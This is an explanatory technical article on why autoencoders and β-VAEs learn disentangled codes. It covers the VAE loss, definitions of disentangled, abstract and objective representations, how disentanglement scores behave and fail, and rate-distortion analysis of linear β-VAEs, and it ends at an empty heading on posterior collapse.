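# Why autoencoders and β-VAEs learn disentangled or abstract features, and what training several learners together adds

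## Autoencoders, variational autoencoders and the β-VAE objective

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns, without labels, to compress data and then rebuild it from the compressed version, called the code. People use autoencoders to remove noise from images, to visualise large datasets and, in some variants, to generate new images. The individual numbers in the code sometimes have a meaning. In a network trained on pictures of faces, one number may represent the direction of the head and another the colour of the skin. Researchers call a code *disentangled* when its numbers correspond one-to-one with such properties.

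The best-known method for learning disentangled codes is the β-VAE, which a team at Google DeepMind published in 2017. Researchers have argued ever since about why it works. In separate work, researchers train several networks together, making them agree on a code or communicate through it. They hope the shared code will be more abstract, or more objective, than what one network learns alone.

### Encoder, code and decoder

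An autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an input x (say, the 4,096 pixel values of a 64 × 64 image) and outputs a short list of numbers z, called the code. Each number in the code is a latent variable, or latent. The decoder takes z and outputs x̂, an image of the original size. Training adjusts both parts to reduce a reconstruction loss, typically the squared error summed over the pixels, ‖x − x̂‖².

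Training an autoencoder counts as self-supervised learning because the input is also the target. Papers on β-VAEs mostly call it "unsupervised", which means the same thing here, since the network gets no labels for what is in the picture.

Reconstruction alone barely constrains the code. If z is as long as x, the network can copy x into z. Even when z is short, a scrambled code works as well as a tidy one if the decoder can unscramble it. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) already described it as well known that reconstruction alone does not yield useful representations. The variational autoencoder (VAE) it introduced adds a second term to the reconstruction objective.

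### The variational autoencoder

A VAE encodes each input x as a Gaussian distribution over the codes that could plausibly stand for it. This distribution, q(z|x), is called the posterior. For every latent j, the encoder outputs its mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ. The covariance matrix is diagonal, so for any single input the noise in one latent is uncorrelated with the noise in the others. Kingma and Welling note in a footnote that this is a simplifying choice and that the method would work without it.

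Next the network draws one code from the cloud:

zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼ εⱼ, with εⱼ drawn from a standard normal distribution.

In this form, the randomness comes from outside the network, so gradients can pass through μⱼ and σⱼ as usual. The decoder then rebuilds the image from the noisy z.

The remaining ingredient is the prior p(z), a fixed distribution over codes. In the standard VAE it is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in every latent, all latents independent. The second term of the loss is the KL divergence from the posterior to this prior. In general KL(q‖p) is the average, over draws from q, of log q(z) − log p(z). It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. For the Gaussians used here it has a closed form:

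KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1).

A latent with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image adds nothing to the KL term, but it carries no information about the image because the decoder receives only noise from it. A latent that encodes an image at μ = 1 with σ = 0.1 adds about 2.3 nats (3.3 bits). The KL term therefore penalizes the network for the information it encodes in each latent.

The two terms come from a single derivation. A VAE is a probabilistic model, and ideally we would train it to maximise log p(x), the log-probability it assigns to the observed images, but this is intractable with a neural decoder. Kingma and Welling split log p(x) into the KL divergence between the encoder's posterior and the model's true posterior, plus a remainder. Because the KL divergence cannot be negative, the remainder is a lower bound on log p(x). It equals the expected log-likelihood of the reconstruction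 minus the KL divergence between the encoder's posterior and the prior.

### The β-VAE loss

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, put one number into this objective. As a loss to minimise, it reads

L = E[−log p(x|z)] + β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The expectation E is over codes z drawn from the encoder's posterior q(z|x). The decoder defines p(x|z), a distribution over images given a code, and −log p(x|z) is the reconstruction error. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance, this is the squared error, up to a scale factor and a constant; with black-and-white pixels, it is the cross-entropy. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE, and the β-VAE usually uses β above 1.

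Higgins and colleagues derived β from the goal of reconstructing the input as well as possible while keeping the KL divergence below a ceiling ε. β is the multiplier that enforces the ceiling. An earlier paper, *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016), used the same coefficient and called it a temperature. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) states that β "constricts the effective encoding capacity of the latent bottleneck".

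The size of β means little apart from the decoder's noise model. If the decoder assumes Gaussian pixel noise of variance v, the loss divides the squared error by v, which has the same effect as multiplying β by v. Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, therefore treats β as a control on how much noise the model assumes in the data. Higgins and colleagues used β = 4 on one dataset and β = 250 on another, with different kinds of decoder, so β = 250 did not necessarily apply sixty times the pressure of β = 4.

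### The decoder Jacobian

Many explanations of disentanglement concern how the decoder's output responds to small changes in the code. Suppose a decoder with two latents draws a white disc, where increasing z₁ moves the disc to the right and increasing z₂ makes it bigger. The decoder Jacobian J is the matrix of slopes ∂x̂ᵢ/∂zⱼ, with a row for each pixel and a column for each latent. Each column can be viewed as an image of how the pixels change when that latent increases. The first column is positive along the disc's right edge and negative along the left, while the second is positive all the way round the edge. The columns are orthogonal because the left and right edges cancel in their dot product.

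The singular value decomposition writes any such matrix as J = U S Vᵀ, a rotation, a stretch and another rotation. If we take a small circle of codes centred on the current code, Vᵀ rotates it within the latent plane, S stretches it into an ellipse, and U places the ellipse in the space of images. The columns of V are the two perpendicular latent directions that J maps onto the ellipse's axes. The stretch factors in S are the singular values.

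Suppose that a unit of z₁ changes the image three times as much as a unit of z₂. Measured along the "shift" and "grow" directions, the columns of J are (3, 0) and (0, 1). V is the identity, so each latent axis maps to an axis of the ellipse. If we rotate the latent plane by 45° and the decoder compensates, the columns become roughly (2.1, −0.7) and (2.1, 0.7). The decoder still draws the same discs, and the singular values are still 3 and 1, but the columns are no longer orthogonal, and changing either latent now both shifts and resizes the disc.

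Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, state the general rule that, when the singular values are distinct and nonzero, the columns of J are orthogonal if and only if V only reorders the axes or flips their signs. When the singular values are equal, the ellipse is a circle and no direction stands out.

### PCA and ICA

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the classical linear way to compress data. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on, keeping only the first few. The coordinates along these directions are uncorrelated. The best solution for an autoencoder with linear layers and squared error spans the same subspace as PCA, but it need not use the same axes. As Rolínek and colleagues point out, inserting any invertible matrix after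 the encoder and its inverse before the decoder leaves the loss unchanged. PCA picks particular axes only because it ranks them by variance, and that ranking need not match anything meaningful in the data.

Linear independent component analysis (ICA) instead assumes that the data are linear mixtures of statistically independent sources, like several voices picked up by several microphones. If two sources are each spread evenly over the same interval, they fill a square when plotted against each other, and mixing turns the square into a slanted parallelogram. ICA first rescales the data until all directions have equal variance, which turns the parallelogram into a tilted square. It then rotates the square until the coordinates are as independent as possible. This recovers the sources up to order, sign and scale, provided that at most one is Gaussian. Two Gaussian sources form a round cloud,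 which looks the same after any rotation. If the mixing is nonlinear, as it is when factors produce pixels, independence alone does not identify the sources.

### Test sets with known factors

A factor of variation is a property that can change from one example to the next. Checking whether a latent has captured one requires knowing the factors. Three image collections recur in this literature. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) contains small white shapes on black, generated as a "unit test" for disentanglement. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) contains rendered images of a coloured object standing on a floor in front of a wall, which Kim and Mnih used in *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018). MPI3D, which Gondal and colleagues presented in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019), shows a robot arm with an object, in three versions: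 a toy simulation, a realistic simulation and real photographs. The MPI3D counts below come from *Function Contrastive Learning of Transferable Meta-Representations* (2020), which used the real version.

| Test set | Images | Factors (number of values) |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 737,280 | shape (3), scale (6), rotation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32) |
| 3D Shapes | 480,000 | floor colour (10), wall colour (10), object colour (10), scale (8), shape (4), orientation (15) |
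| MPI3D | 1,036,800 per version | object colour (6), object shape (6), object size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), two arm rotations (40 each) |

In each row, multiplying together the number of values for each factor gives the number of images, so every combination occurs once. The factors are therefore exactly independent, which is rarely true of real-world photographs.

### The 2017 result

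Higgins and colleagues first supported their case with images called latent traversals. To produce a traversal, one encodes an image, holds all latents but one fixed, varies the remaining latent over a range such as −3 to 3, and decodes at each step. If that latent is disentangled, the decoded images differ in only one respect.

On images of chairs (β = 5), separate latents of the β-VAE controlled the viewing angle, the width of the chair and the style of its legs, while the ordinary VAE mixed width with leg style. On rendered 3D faces (β = 20), the VAE did fairly well too, but it had trouble turning the head smoothly. The gap was widest on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs (β = 250), where the β-VAE separated head angle, emotion and hair style, while the VAE changed emotion and gender along with the angle. The β-VAE did not cleanly separate sunglasses, which InfoGAN, a rival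 method built on a generative adversarial network, sometimes isolated.

On dSprites, a β-VAE with β = 4 and ten latents encoded horizontal position, vertical position and scale in one latent each. Two more latents encoded rotation and behaved like the sine and cosine of the angle. Unused latents kept a KL divergence near zero. Disentanglement got worse when Higgins and colleagues thinned out the factor values so that neighbouring images differed more, and the smaller number of images did not fully account for the decline.

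To put a number on this, they devised a score:

1. Pick a factor, say scale, and generate pairs of images that share its value and differ at random in everything else.
2. Encode both images of each pair, take the absolute difference in every latent, and average over many pairs.
3. Train a linear classifier to guess from these averages which factor stayed fixed. Its accuracy is the score.

If scale has its own latent, that latent barely differs within the pairs, so the guess is easy. On dSprites, the β-VAE scored 99.2%, the VAE 61.6%, an untrained VAE 44.1%, PCA 84.9% and ICA 42.0%. Random guessing among the four factors would score 25%. PCA beat the ordinary VAE by a wide margin, so a linear method could achieve a fair amount of this score.

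The appendix gives reasons for caution. Higgins and colleagues computed thirty scores for each model (three classifiers for each of ten training runs) and discarded the lower half to remove runs that had diverged, so the reported spread of ±0.1% describes only the better half. They also left shape out of the score. In a separate test, a linear classifier identified the shape 50% of the time from the β-VAE's latents and 60% of the time with ICA, compared with 33% for guessing among the three shapes.

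A replication, *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021), also found that the β-VAE scored higher than the VAE for β above 1, but by less than in 2017, and it did not reproduce the near-perfect 2017 score. At β = 10, the score was 77% with all five factors (standard deviation 11 points) and 87% without shape (standard deviation 16 points). At β = 0.1, the corresponding scores were 65% and 82%. With standard deviations this large, a single training run is weak evidence.

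Higgins and colleagues chose β either with the score, which needs some labelled factors, or by judging by eye which value gave the cleanest traversals. So although the training uses no labels, the choice of model depends on somebody's idea of what the factors are.

### The puzzle

None of this explains why the method works. The loss contains pixels, a decoder, and a prior that treats all latents alike, but no term that refers to position, scale or the angle of a head. Rolínek and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an ideal code for faces whose three latents are head angle, skin brightness and hair length. Rotating that code in three dimensions can turn the first latent into 0.75 × angle + 0.25 × brightness + 0.61 × hair length. A decoder that undoes the rotation reconstructs every face as well as before, even though no latent corresponds to a single feature. The prior gives no obvious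 reason to prefer the original code, because rotating a standard normal distribution leaves it unchanged.

There are infinitely many such rotations, and only a handful of them (reorderings and sign flips) keep the factors on separate axes. A network that picked a rotation at random would almost never pick one of these. Yet Higgins and colleagues found that alignment with factors people recognise is "very common", though not guaranteed, and Allen notes that even the plain VAE with β = 1 often shows this alignment.

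## What "disentangled", "abstract" and "objective" mean, and how they are measured

Whether a network's latents match the factors depends on what counts as a match. The 2017 β-VAE used two latents to represent the rotation of dSprites shapes, which is a defect under one definition of "disentangled" and correct under another. People use "abstract" and "objective" even more loosely.

### Disentangled codes

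Ridgeway and Mozer, in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (2018), build on an earlier proposal by Eastwood and Williams and separate three properties of a code:

- modularity: each latent carries information about at most one factor;
- compactness: each factor sits in a single latent;
- explicitness: a simple predictor, such as a linear one, can recover every factor from the code.

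If two latents store a disc's size and a third stores its position, the code is modular but not compact. Storing both numbers in one latent, with the position's digits after the size's, makes the code compact, but it is no longer modular and a linear predictor cannot recover the position.

The one-to-one sense of "disentangled" requires both modularity and compactness. Ridgeway and Mozer propose defining the term by modularity and explicitness instead, without compactness. They agree that compact codes are easier to interpret, but argue that forcing a code to be compact can affect its usefulness.

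Rotation shows that one factor can need more than one latent, because a single continuous latent cannot give every orientation a different value. Suppose a latent z(θ) varies continuously with the angle θ, and let d(θ) = z(θ + 180°) − z(θ). Another half turn completes the circle, so d(θ + 180°) = −d(θ). Since d is continuous and takes opposite values, it must be zero at some angle, where z is the same for two opposite orientations. The pair (cos θ, sin θ) distinguishes every orientation but uses two latents.

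*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018), by Higgins and others, allows for such cases by starting from transformations. Shifting an object sideways, shifting it upwards and recolouring it are all transformations that one can combine and undo, so together they form a group G. Suppose that G is a direct product G₁ × … × Gₙ, which implies that transformations from different subgroups give the same result in either order. A code is disentangled with respect to this decomposition if it meets two conditions:

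1. Transforming the scene and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it first and then applying a corresponding transformation to the code.
2. The code splits into n parts, and the transformations in Gᵢ change only part i.

If each subgroup also acts on its part linearly, by a matrix, the code is a linear disentangled representation. The pair (cos θ, sin θ) qualifies because rotating the object by some angle multiplies the pair by a 2 × 2 rotation matrix. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) points out that the definition assumes no particular dimension or basis for each part. The definition therefore does not specify how the latent axes are oriented within a part.

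The definition also depends on the chosen decomposition. All rotations of a three-dimensional object belong in one part of the code. They can't be split into separate parts for the x, y and z axes, because the result of two rotations about different axes depends on their order. Higgins and her co-authors assume that the structure of the world dictates a natural decomposition, such as one into position and colour.

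The natural decomposition of colour is less clear. We can describe a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue (RGB), or by its hue (an angle on the colour wheel), saturation and brightness. Dimming the light changes all three RGB values, but only the brightness in the other system. Adding blue to orange changes one RGB value, but both the hue and the saturation. A code that is modular in one system is therefore mixed in the other. In the 3D Shapes dataset, object colour is one factor with ten values. By that standard, three latents for red, green and blue would be modular, since each depends only on object colour, but not compact.

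### Abstract codes

In one sense of the word, a code is "abstract" if it leaves out detail. *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex* uses the word this way. Participants learned two sets of objects, each set arranged on a graph. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, reflected how far apart two positions were, even when the objects came from different graphs. The signal tracked the structure the graphs shared, without the detail of which object was at each position.

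An encoder f is invariant to a change t if f(t(x)) = f(x) for every input x. An encoder that gives every input the same code passes this test for every t, so anyone claiming invariance also needs to say what information the code keeps.

Good performance on a task does not show that a code has discarded any information. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) splits a predictor into an encoder, which produces the code, and a head, which turns the code into a prediction. If we append a photograph's background to the code and the head ignores it, the predictions stay the same, but the code is no longer invariant to the background. We therefore have to examine the code itself to find out whether it is invariant.

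Neuroscientists often call a code "abstract" in a geometric sense, meaning that a linear readout learned in one condition still works in another. Suppose a code represents a large disc, a small disc, a large square and a small square as four points. If the points form a rectangle, a line that separates the discs by size also separates the squares by size. If each of the four combinations instead has its own latent, the code contains the same information, but a readout trained on the two discs gives the same output for both squares.

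The usual measure of abstraction is cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP), which is how accurately a classifier performs in a condition it wasn't trained on. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* reports it for people pursuing prey on a screen. The researchers trained a classifier to tell from neural activity whether the participant was on the left or right. When they applied it to the position of the prey the participant had chosen, CCGP was 0.73. For the other prey it was 0.32, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which suggests that neural activity encoded that prey's position along a similar axis with left and right swapped.

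A rectangle is still a rectangle after rotation, so a code can have this geometry even if no single latent represents only size. The code also doesn't need to discard any detail.

People also call a code abstract when it represents kinds of things, for example that an image shows a chair, whichever chair it is. This class-level content is different from invariance, since a code containing only the viewing angle is invariant to the chair's style but doesn't represent that the object is a chair. The 2017 β-VAE did well by the one-to-one standard on position and scale in dSprites, but shape, the class-level content, was hard for a linear classifier to read from its code.

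### Objective codes

Calling a representation objective can mean that different learners arrive at it, or that it is correct. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, define both ideas precisely. Let f and f′ be encoders from two training runs that both reach the minimum of the expected loss. The representation is *statistically identifiable*, up to an error ε, if for every such pair there is a simple transformation h with

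‖f − h∘f′‖ ≤ ε.

It is *structurally identifiable* if there is a fixed target u, the true factors behind each input, such that for every such encoder there is an h with

‖h∘f − u‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars denote the largest discrepancy over the data, ignoring cases of probability zero. One has to choose in advance which transformations h to allow. These might be all invertible linear maps, only rigid transformations (rotations, reflections and shifts), or only reorderings and sign flips. Two runs whose codes differ by a 45° rotation agree up to rigid transformations, but not up to reorderings and sign flips.

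Correctness implies agreement. If two encoders each come within δ of u after a rigid transformation, then a rigid transformation brings one within 2δ of the other. For transformations that can stretch the code, Nelson and colleagues' proof multiplies this bound by a constant.

Agreement does not imply correctness, as Nelson and colleagues illustrate with linear regression on curved data. As a numerical example, suppose that y = x² and that x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With enough data, everyone who fits a straight line by least squares gets y = x − 1/6. This line is statistically identifiable, but it is only the best straight-line approximation to the curve, and at x = 0 it predicts a negative value that never occurs. Learners with the same architecture and loss can share an error in the same way.

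Nelson and colleagues' definition of statistical identifiability applies to repeated runs of one model on one data distribution. It does not cover learners that have different views of the world or different losses. Agreement between such learners would be harder to attribute to a shared design.

Structural identifiability also requires someone to choose u. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, give the example of an electric circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance times current gives voltage, so temperature and current determine the other two. A code with two latents and a code with four can describe the circuit equally well, and which is better depends on what the code is for.

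### Scoring a code against known factors

The standard disentanglement scores all compare a code with a list of true factors. To see how the scores differ, let a and b be two independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and compare the code (a, b) with the code (a+b, a−b). The second code is the first rotated and stretched, with the sign of one coordinate reversed. A decoder can recover a and b exactly from either code.

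The **β-VAE score**, from 2017, is the accuracy of a classifier that guesses which factor stayed fixed within pairs of inputs. With the code (a, b), fixing a factor keeps its latent constant, so the classifier is always right. With (a+b, a−b), fixing either factor leaves both latents varying equally with the other, so the classifier can only guess and scores 50%. According to Ridgeway and Mozer, this test measures modularity but not compactness or explicitness. The score isn't lowered when two latents encode the same factor, because both stay constant when that factor is fixed.

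The **mutual information gap (MIG)** is based on the mutual information between a latent z and a factor s, I(z; s) = H(s) − H(s|z), which is how much knowing z reduces the uncertainty (entropy) about s. For each factor, MIG takes the highest mutual information with any latent, subtracts the second highest, and divides the difference by the factor's entropy. The score is the average over factors.

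In the code (a, b), the first latent shares 1 bit with a and the second shares none, so the gap is 1. In the mixed code (a+b, a−b), a+b is 0 or 2 half the time, which determines a. The rest of the time it is 1, which leaves a completely uncertain. So a+b shares 0.5 bit with a. The same reasoning gives 0.5 bit for a−b with a, and for both latents with b, so the gap is 0 for both factors.

MIG measures compactness, so it is also 0 for an angle θ encoded as (cos θ, sin θ), where both latents carry the same amount of information about θ. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review that tested many scores on codes for angles, found that MIG cannot measure how far a code is from being compact.

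**DCI.** Eastwood and Williams's framework has three scores: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. They correspond to modularity, compactness and explicitness. One trains a predictor, or probe, for each factor and records how important each latent i was for predicting each factor j. Dividing latent i's importances by their sum gives proportions pᵢ, and with d factors its disentanglement is

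Dᵢ = 1 − H(pᵢ) / log d.

A latent's disentanglement score is 1 if it matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all. The overall score averages these scores, giving more weight to more important latents. Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor across the latents, and informativeness measures how accurately the probes predict the factors. In the mixed code, a is half the sum of the latents and b is half their difference. Both latents matter equally for both factors, so disentanglement and completeness are 0, while informativeness is 1.

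**MCC and R².** The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average absolute correlation between factors and latents when each factor is paired with one latent to make that average as high as possible. R² is the share of the factors' variance that a regression on the whole code, usually a linear one, can explain.

Hsu and colleagues introduced **InfoMEC** in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023). It consists of three scores, each from 0 to 1. In decreasing order of importance, they are InfoM for modularity, InfoE for explicitness and InfoC for compactness. As *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) explains, InfoM divides each latent's largest normalised mutual information with any factor by the sum of its normalised mutual information with all factors. It then averages this ratio over latents and rescales it, so that latents tied to a single factor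 score 1 and latents shared equally among all factors score 0. In the mixed code the ratio is 0.5, the lowest possible with two factors, so InfoM is 0. Hsu and colleagues object that DCI's results depend on the settings of a probe that uses all latents together. InfoM and InfoC avoid this by comparing one latent with one factor at a time.

| Score | What it measures | (a, b) | (a+b, a−b) |
|---|---|---|---|
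| β-VAE score | modularity | 100% | 50% |
| MIG | compactness | 1 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement | modularity | 1 | 0 |
| DCI completeness | compactness | 1 | 0 |
| DCI informativeness | explicitness | 1 | 1 |
| MCC | one-to-one correlation | 1 | 0.71 |
| R² (linear) | linear recoverability | 1 | 1 |
| InfoM, InfoC | modularity, compactness | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| InfoE | explicitness | 1 | 1 |

Here, a code in which both latents mix both factors equally has an MCC of 0.71, which might look decent on its own.

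With continuous latents, the mutual information also has to be estimated. For a related modularity score, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) sorted the latent values of 10,000 points into 20 bins. The result depends partly on the number of points and bins.

### When the scores mislead

Joshi and colleagues tested the scores without training an encoder, so any failure is due to the score itself. They drew factors at random, built codes from them by formula and compared each score with the known quality of the code. Most tests used five factors and 1,000 samples.

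When factors are correlated, MCC can give a mixed code a high score. Take two factors z₁ and z₂ with correlation ρ, and a code with latents z₁ + 0.5z₂ and 0.5z₁ + z₂. Joshi and colleagues' formula gives an MCC of 0.89 when the factors are independent and 0.99 when ρ = 0.9, although the mixing is the same. MIG can instead score a perfect code too low. Its score for a perfect code fell from about 0.8 for independent factors to about 0.2 at a correlation of 0.99, because each latent then also carries information about the other factors. DCI disentanglement separated perfect from mixed codes better than MCC did, but it dropped almost to zero even for moderate mixing.

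Some metrics also fail to penalize missing factors. If there are ten independent factors and the code contains only one of them, MCC is still 1, because it covers only the factors that can be paired with a latent. R² falls to about 0.1, as it should. The paper is inconsistent about DCI disentanglement. It proves that the score tends to 1 however many factors are missing, because a factor that no latent predicts gets no weight, but its plotted scores decline steadily as more factors go missing.

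A representation that leaves out a factor loses no information if the other factors determine it. Leaving out a factor that was the cube of one other factor did not lower R² or DCI disentanglement. But when the missing factor depended jointly on two others, as voltage depends on current and resistance, both scores wrongly fell. MCC stayed at 1 in both cases.

Extra latents can make the scores too low or too high. When Joshi and colleagues spread each factor over several latents without mixing factors, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two latents per factor to about 0.65 with ten, even though every factor remained recoverable. For linearly mixed codes, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many latents as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many.

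A code of pure noise should score 0, but its MCC was 0.83 when there were half as many latents as samples. Chance correlations in a sample of size n are typically around 1/√n, and MCC uses the largest among m latents, which is about √(2 log m / n). Joshi and colleagues advise against trusting MCC when m/n exceeds 0.1. That rule may be too strict for larger samples, since 64 latents and 500 samples exceed this limit even though the formula gives a chance correlation of only about 0.13. Joshi and colleagues also suggest reporting the score of a random code of the same size alongside the real code's score, which works for both small and large samples.

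R² stayed near 0 for noise and did not rise when factors were correlated, so it is the least likely of these scores to give a false positive. But it gives (a, b) and (a+b, a−b) the same score, so it can't show whether the latent axes match the factors. MCC can show this under the right conditions, and it is the most common choice. Joshi and colleagues found that, of 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA, 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI.

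These failures apply only partly to the β-VAE experiments. The factors in dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D are independent by construction, so correlation cannot inflate the scores there. Extra latents are common (Higgins and colleagues used ten for dSprites), but the main scores still separated mixed from unmixed codes when there were twice as many latents as factors. Joshi and colleagues also did not test noisy encoders or discrete factors, and a β-VAE trained on dSprites involves both.

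## Bottlenecks and regularisers: what compression does and does not do

Compression determines which information about the input the code keeps. It may also determine how that information is distributed across the latents, and only this second effect could explain why single latents match single factors. One can test whether a training loss favours particular axes by rotating the code, having the decoder undo the rotation, and checking whether the loss changes.

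### The narrow layer

The simplest compressor is a linear autoencoder with k latents, fewer than its inputs, which finds the PCA subspace but not its axes. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that the squared error has no minimum at any other subspace. *PCAE* (2026) gives the solutions for data with mean zero. If the columns of U are the k directions of greatest variance, the best encoders are QUᵀ and the matching decoders are UQ⁻¹, for any invertible k × k matrix Q.

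Suppose an input has PCA coordinates c₁ = 3 and c₂ = 1. One optimal network encodes it as (3, 1). Another encodes it as (c₁ + c₂, c₂) = (4, 1), and its decoder subtracts the second latent from the first before rebuilding the input. Both networks have the same error on every input.

Penalising all squared weights equally removes part of this freedom. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) showed that Q must then be a rotation or reflection, which leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged. Penalising some latents more than others removes the rotations too, and *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (Bao and colleagues, 2020) used this to obtain the individual components in order. According to *PCAE*, such schemes do not extend to nonlinear autoencoders.

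### The KL term as a price on information

Averaged over inputs, the KL term of a VAE is an upper bound on the information that the latents carry about the input, so β acts as a penalty per nat. In a linear β-VAE, we can calculate what the network keeps at each value of β.

Suppose one latent encodes one direction in the data, along which the variance is λ. The encoder computes z = wx + sε, and the decoder computes x̂ = uz and assumes noise of variance σ².

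1. Scaling z up and u down by the same factor leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The average KL is lowest when z has an overall variance of 1, so w²λ + s² = 1.
2. The best decoder weight is then u = wλ. The average squared error, or distortion, is D = λs², and the average KL, or rate, is ½ log(1/s²) = ½ log(λ/D).
3. Up to a constant, the loss for this direction is D/(2σ²) + (β/2) log(λ/D). Its slope with respect to D is 1/(2σ²) − β/(2D), which is zero at D = βσ².

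Ignoring the input and always outputting the mean gives a distortion of λ. The network therefore encodes the direction only if λ is above βσ², with distortion βσ² and rate ½ log(λ/βσ²). Below this threshold, the latent carries no information. Wang and Ziyin (2022) solved the model with many latents in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* and found the same threshold. The threshold does not depend on the variance of the prior.

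With σ² = 0.1 and three directions, the results are:

| Variance λ | Rate at β = 1 (nats) | Distortion at β = 1 | Rate at β = 4 (nats) | Distortion at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.84 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Total | 3.45 | 0.30 | 1.61 | 1.05 |

Quadrupling β removes ½ log 4 = 0.69 nats from each direction that stays active. The weakest direction had only 0.46 nats, so it becomes inactive.

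A layer with two latents and no noise would also lose the weakest direction, but it would reproduce the other two perfectly. The β-VAE shrinks those two, giving reconstructed variances of 3.6 and 0.6 instead of 4 and 1. Wang and Ziyin compare this to the difference between hard and soft thresholding in statistics.

The threshold depends on pixel variance, which need not reflect importance. In a video game, the ball may cover four pixels while a flickering background covers thousands, so as β rises, the model would stop encoding the ball before the background.

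The calculation assumes that each latent encodes one principal direction. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues prove in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (2019) that this holds at the optimum when the variances are distinct. It holds because the posterior is diagonal, not because of the size of β. When Stühmer, Turner and Nowozin varied β in a linear model in *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), the best directions stayed the same.

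### Overlapping codes

With a nonlinear decoder there is no such formula, but Burgess and colleagues give an intuitive account in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*. To reduce the KL term, the encoder has to widen the posteriors or move their means together, so the posteriors of different images overlap. The decoder then receives codes that could have come from several images. Confusing similar images adds little reconstruction error, so the overlap adds the least error when similar images have neighbouring codes.

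One test used images of a blurred white spot that varied only in two factors, its horizontal and vertical position. A β-VAE with β = 150 used two latents, and a small step in either moved the spot slightly. An ordinary VAE spread the two factors over four latents, and in places a small step made the spot jump or produced two spots.

Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, reach a similar view of β by rearranging the loss. Writing H(q) for the entropy of the posterior, the KL term becomes

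−β KL(q‖p) = [H(q) + E log p(z)^β] + (β − 1) H(q).

Up to a constant, the bracket is the KL term of an ordinary VAE whose prior is p^β. For a standard normal prior, p^β is a normal distribution with variance 1/β, so the bracket only rescales the code. The remaining term increases the objective when the posteriors are noisier. β therefore mainly controls how much the posteriors of different images overlap. With too little overlap, the code becomes a lookup table in which neighbouring codes need not represent similar images, and with too much, it carries hardly any information.

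Rotating the latent space changes neither entropy nor the standard normal prior, so Mathieu and colleagues conclude that the β-VAE objective by itself has no preferred axes. But a rotation can turn a posterior's diagonal covariance into a non-diagonal one, which the usual encoder cannot represent.

### The order in which factors appear

Gradually lowering the penalty on information makes a network encode more directions, one at a time. In the linear example with variances 4, 1 and 0.25, a network limited to less than 0.69 nats encodes only the first direction. It starts to encode the second at 0.69 nats and the third at 2.08 nats.

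Burgess and colleagues looked for the same pattern in dSprites. They replaced β with a target C for the KL divergence:

L = E[−log p(x|z)] + γ |KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − C|,

with γ = 1,000, large enough to keep the KL divergence close to C. To find out which information is worth encoding at each capacity, they gave the network the true factors instead of images, and let it learn how much noise to add to each. C rose from 0.5 to 25 nats during training.

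Below 5 nats, the network encoded only position, splitting the capacity equally between the horizontal and vertical coordinates. It began encoding scale at around 6 nats. The reconstructions had the right shape by 15.4 nats and the right rotation by 23.8. Position comes first because misplacing a shape by a few pixels makes most of its edge pixels wrong.

The inputs to this model were already separate factors, so the experiment shows the order in which information becomes worth encoding, but not whether a network given pixels would put each factor in its own latent. Burgess and colleagues hypothesise that it would, because factors that contribute differently to the reconstruction need different amounts of noise, and a diagonal posterior can only apply different amounts of noise to different latents. This argument gives no reason to prefer horizontal and vertical axes over the two diagonals,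 since both coordinates contribute equally to the reconstruction.

They then trained an actual β-VAE on coloured dSprites, raising C from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps. Its latents, ranked by KL divergence, controlled vertical position, horizontal position, scale, shape and rotation, followed by three for colour. The reconstructions were sharp because the bottleneck was wide by the end of training. The evidence for disentanglement is a set of traversal images, with no scores over repeated runs.

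### Posterior collapse

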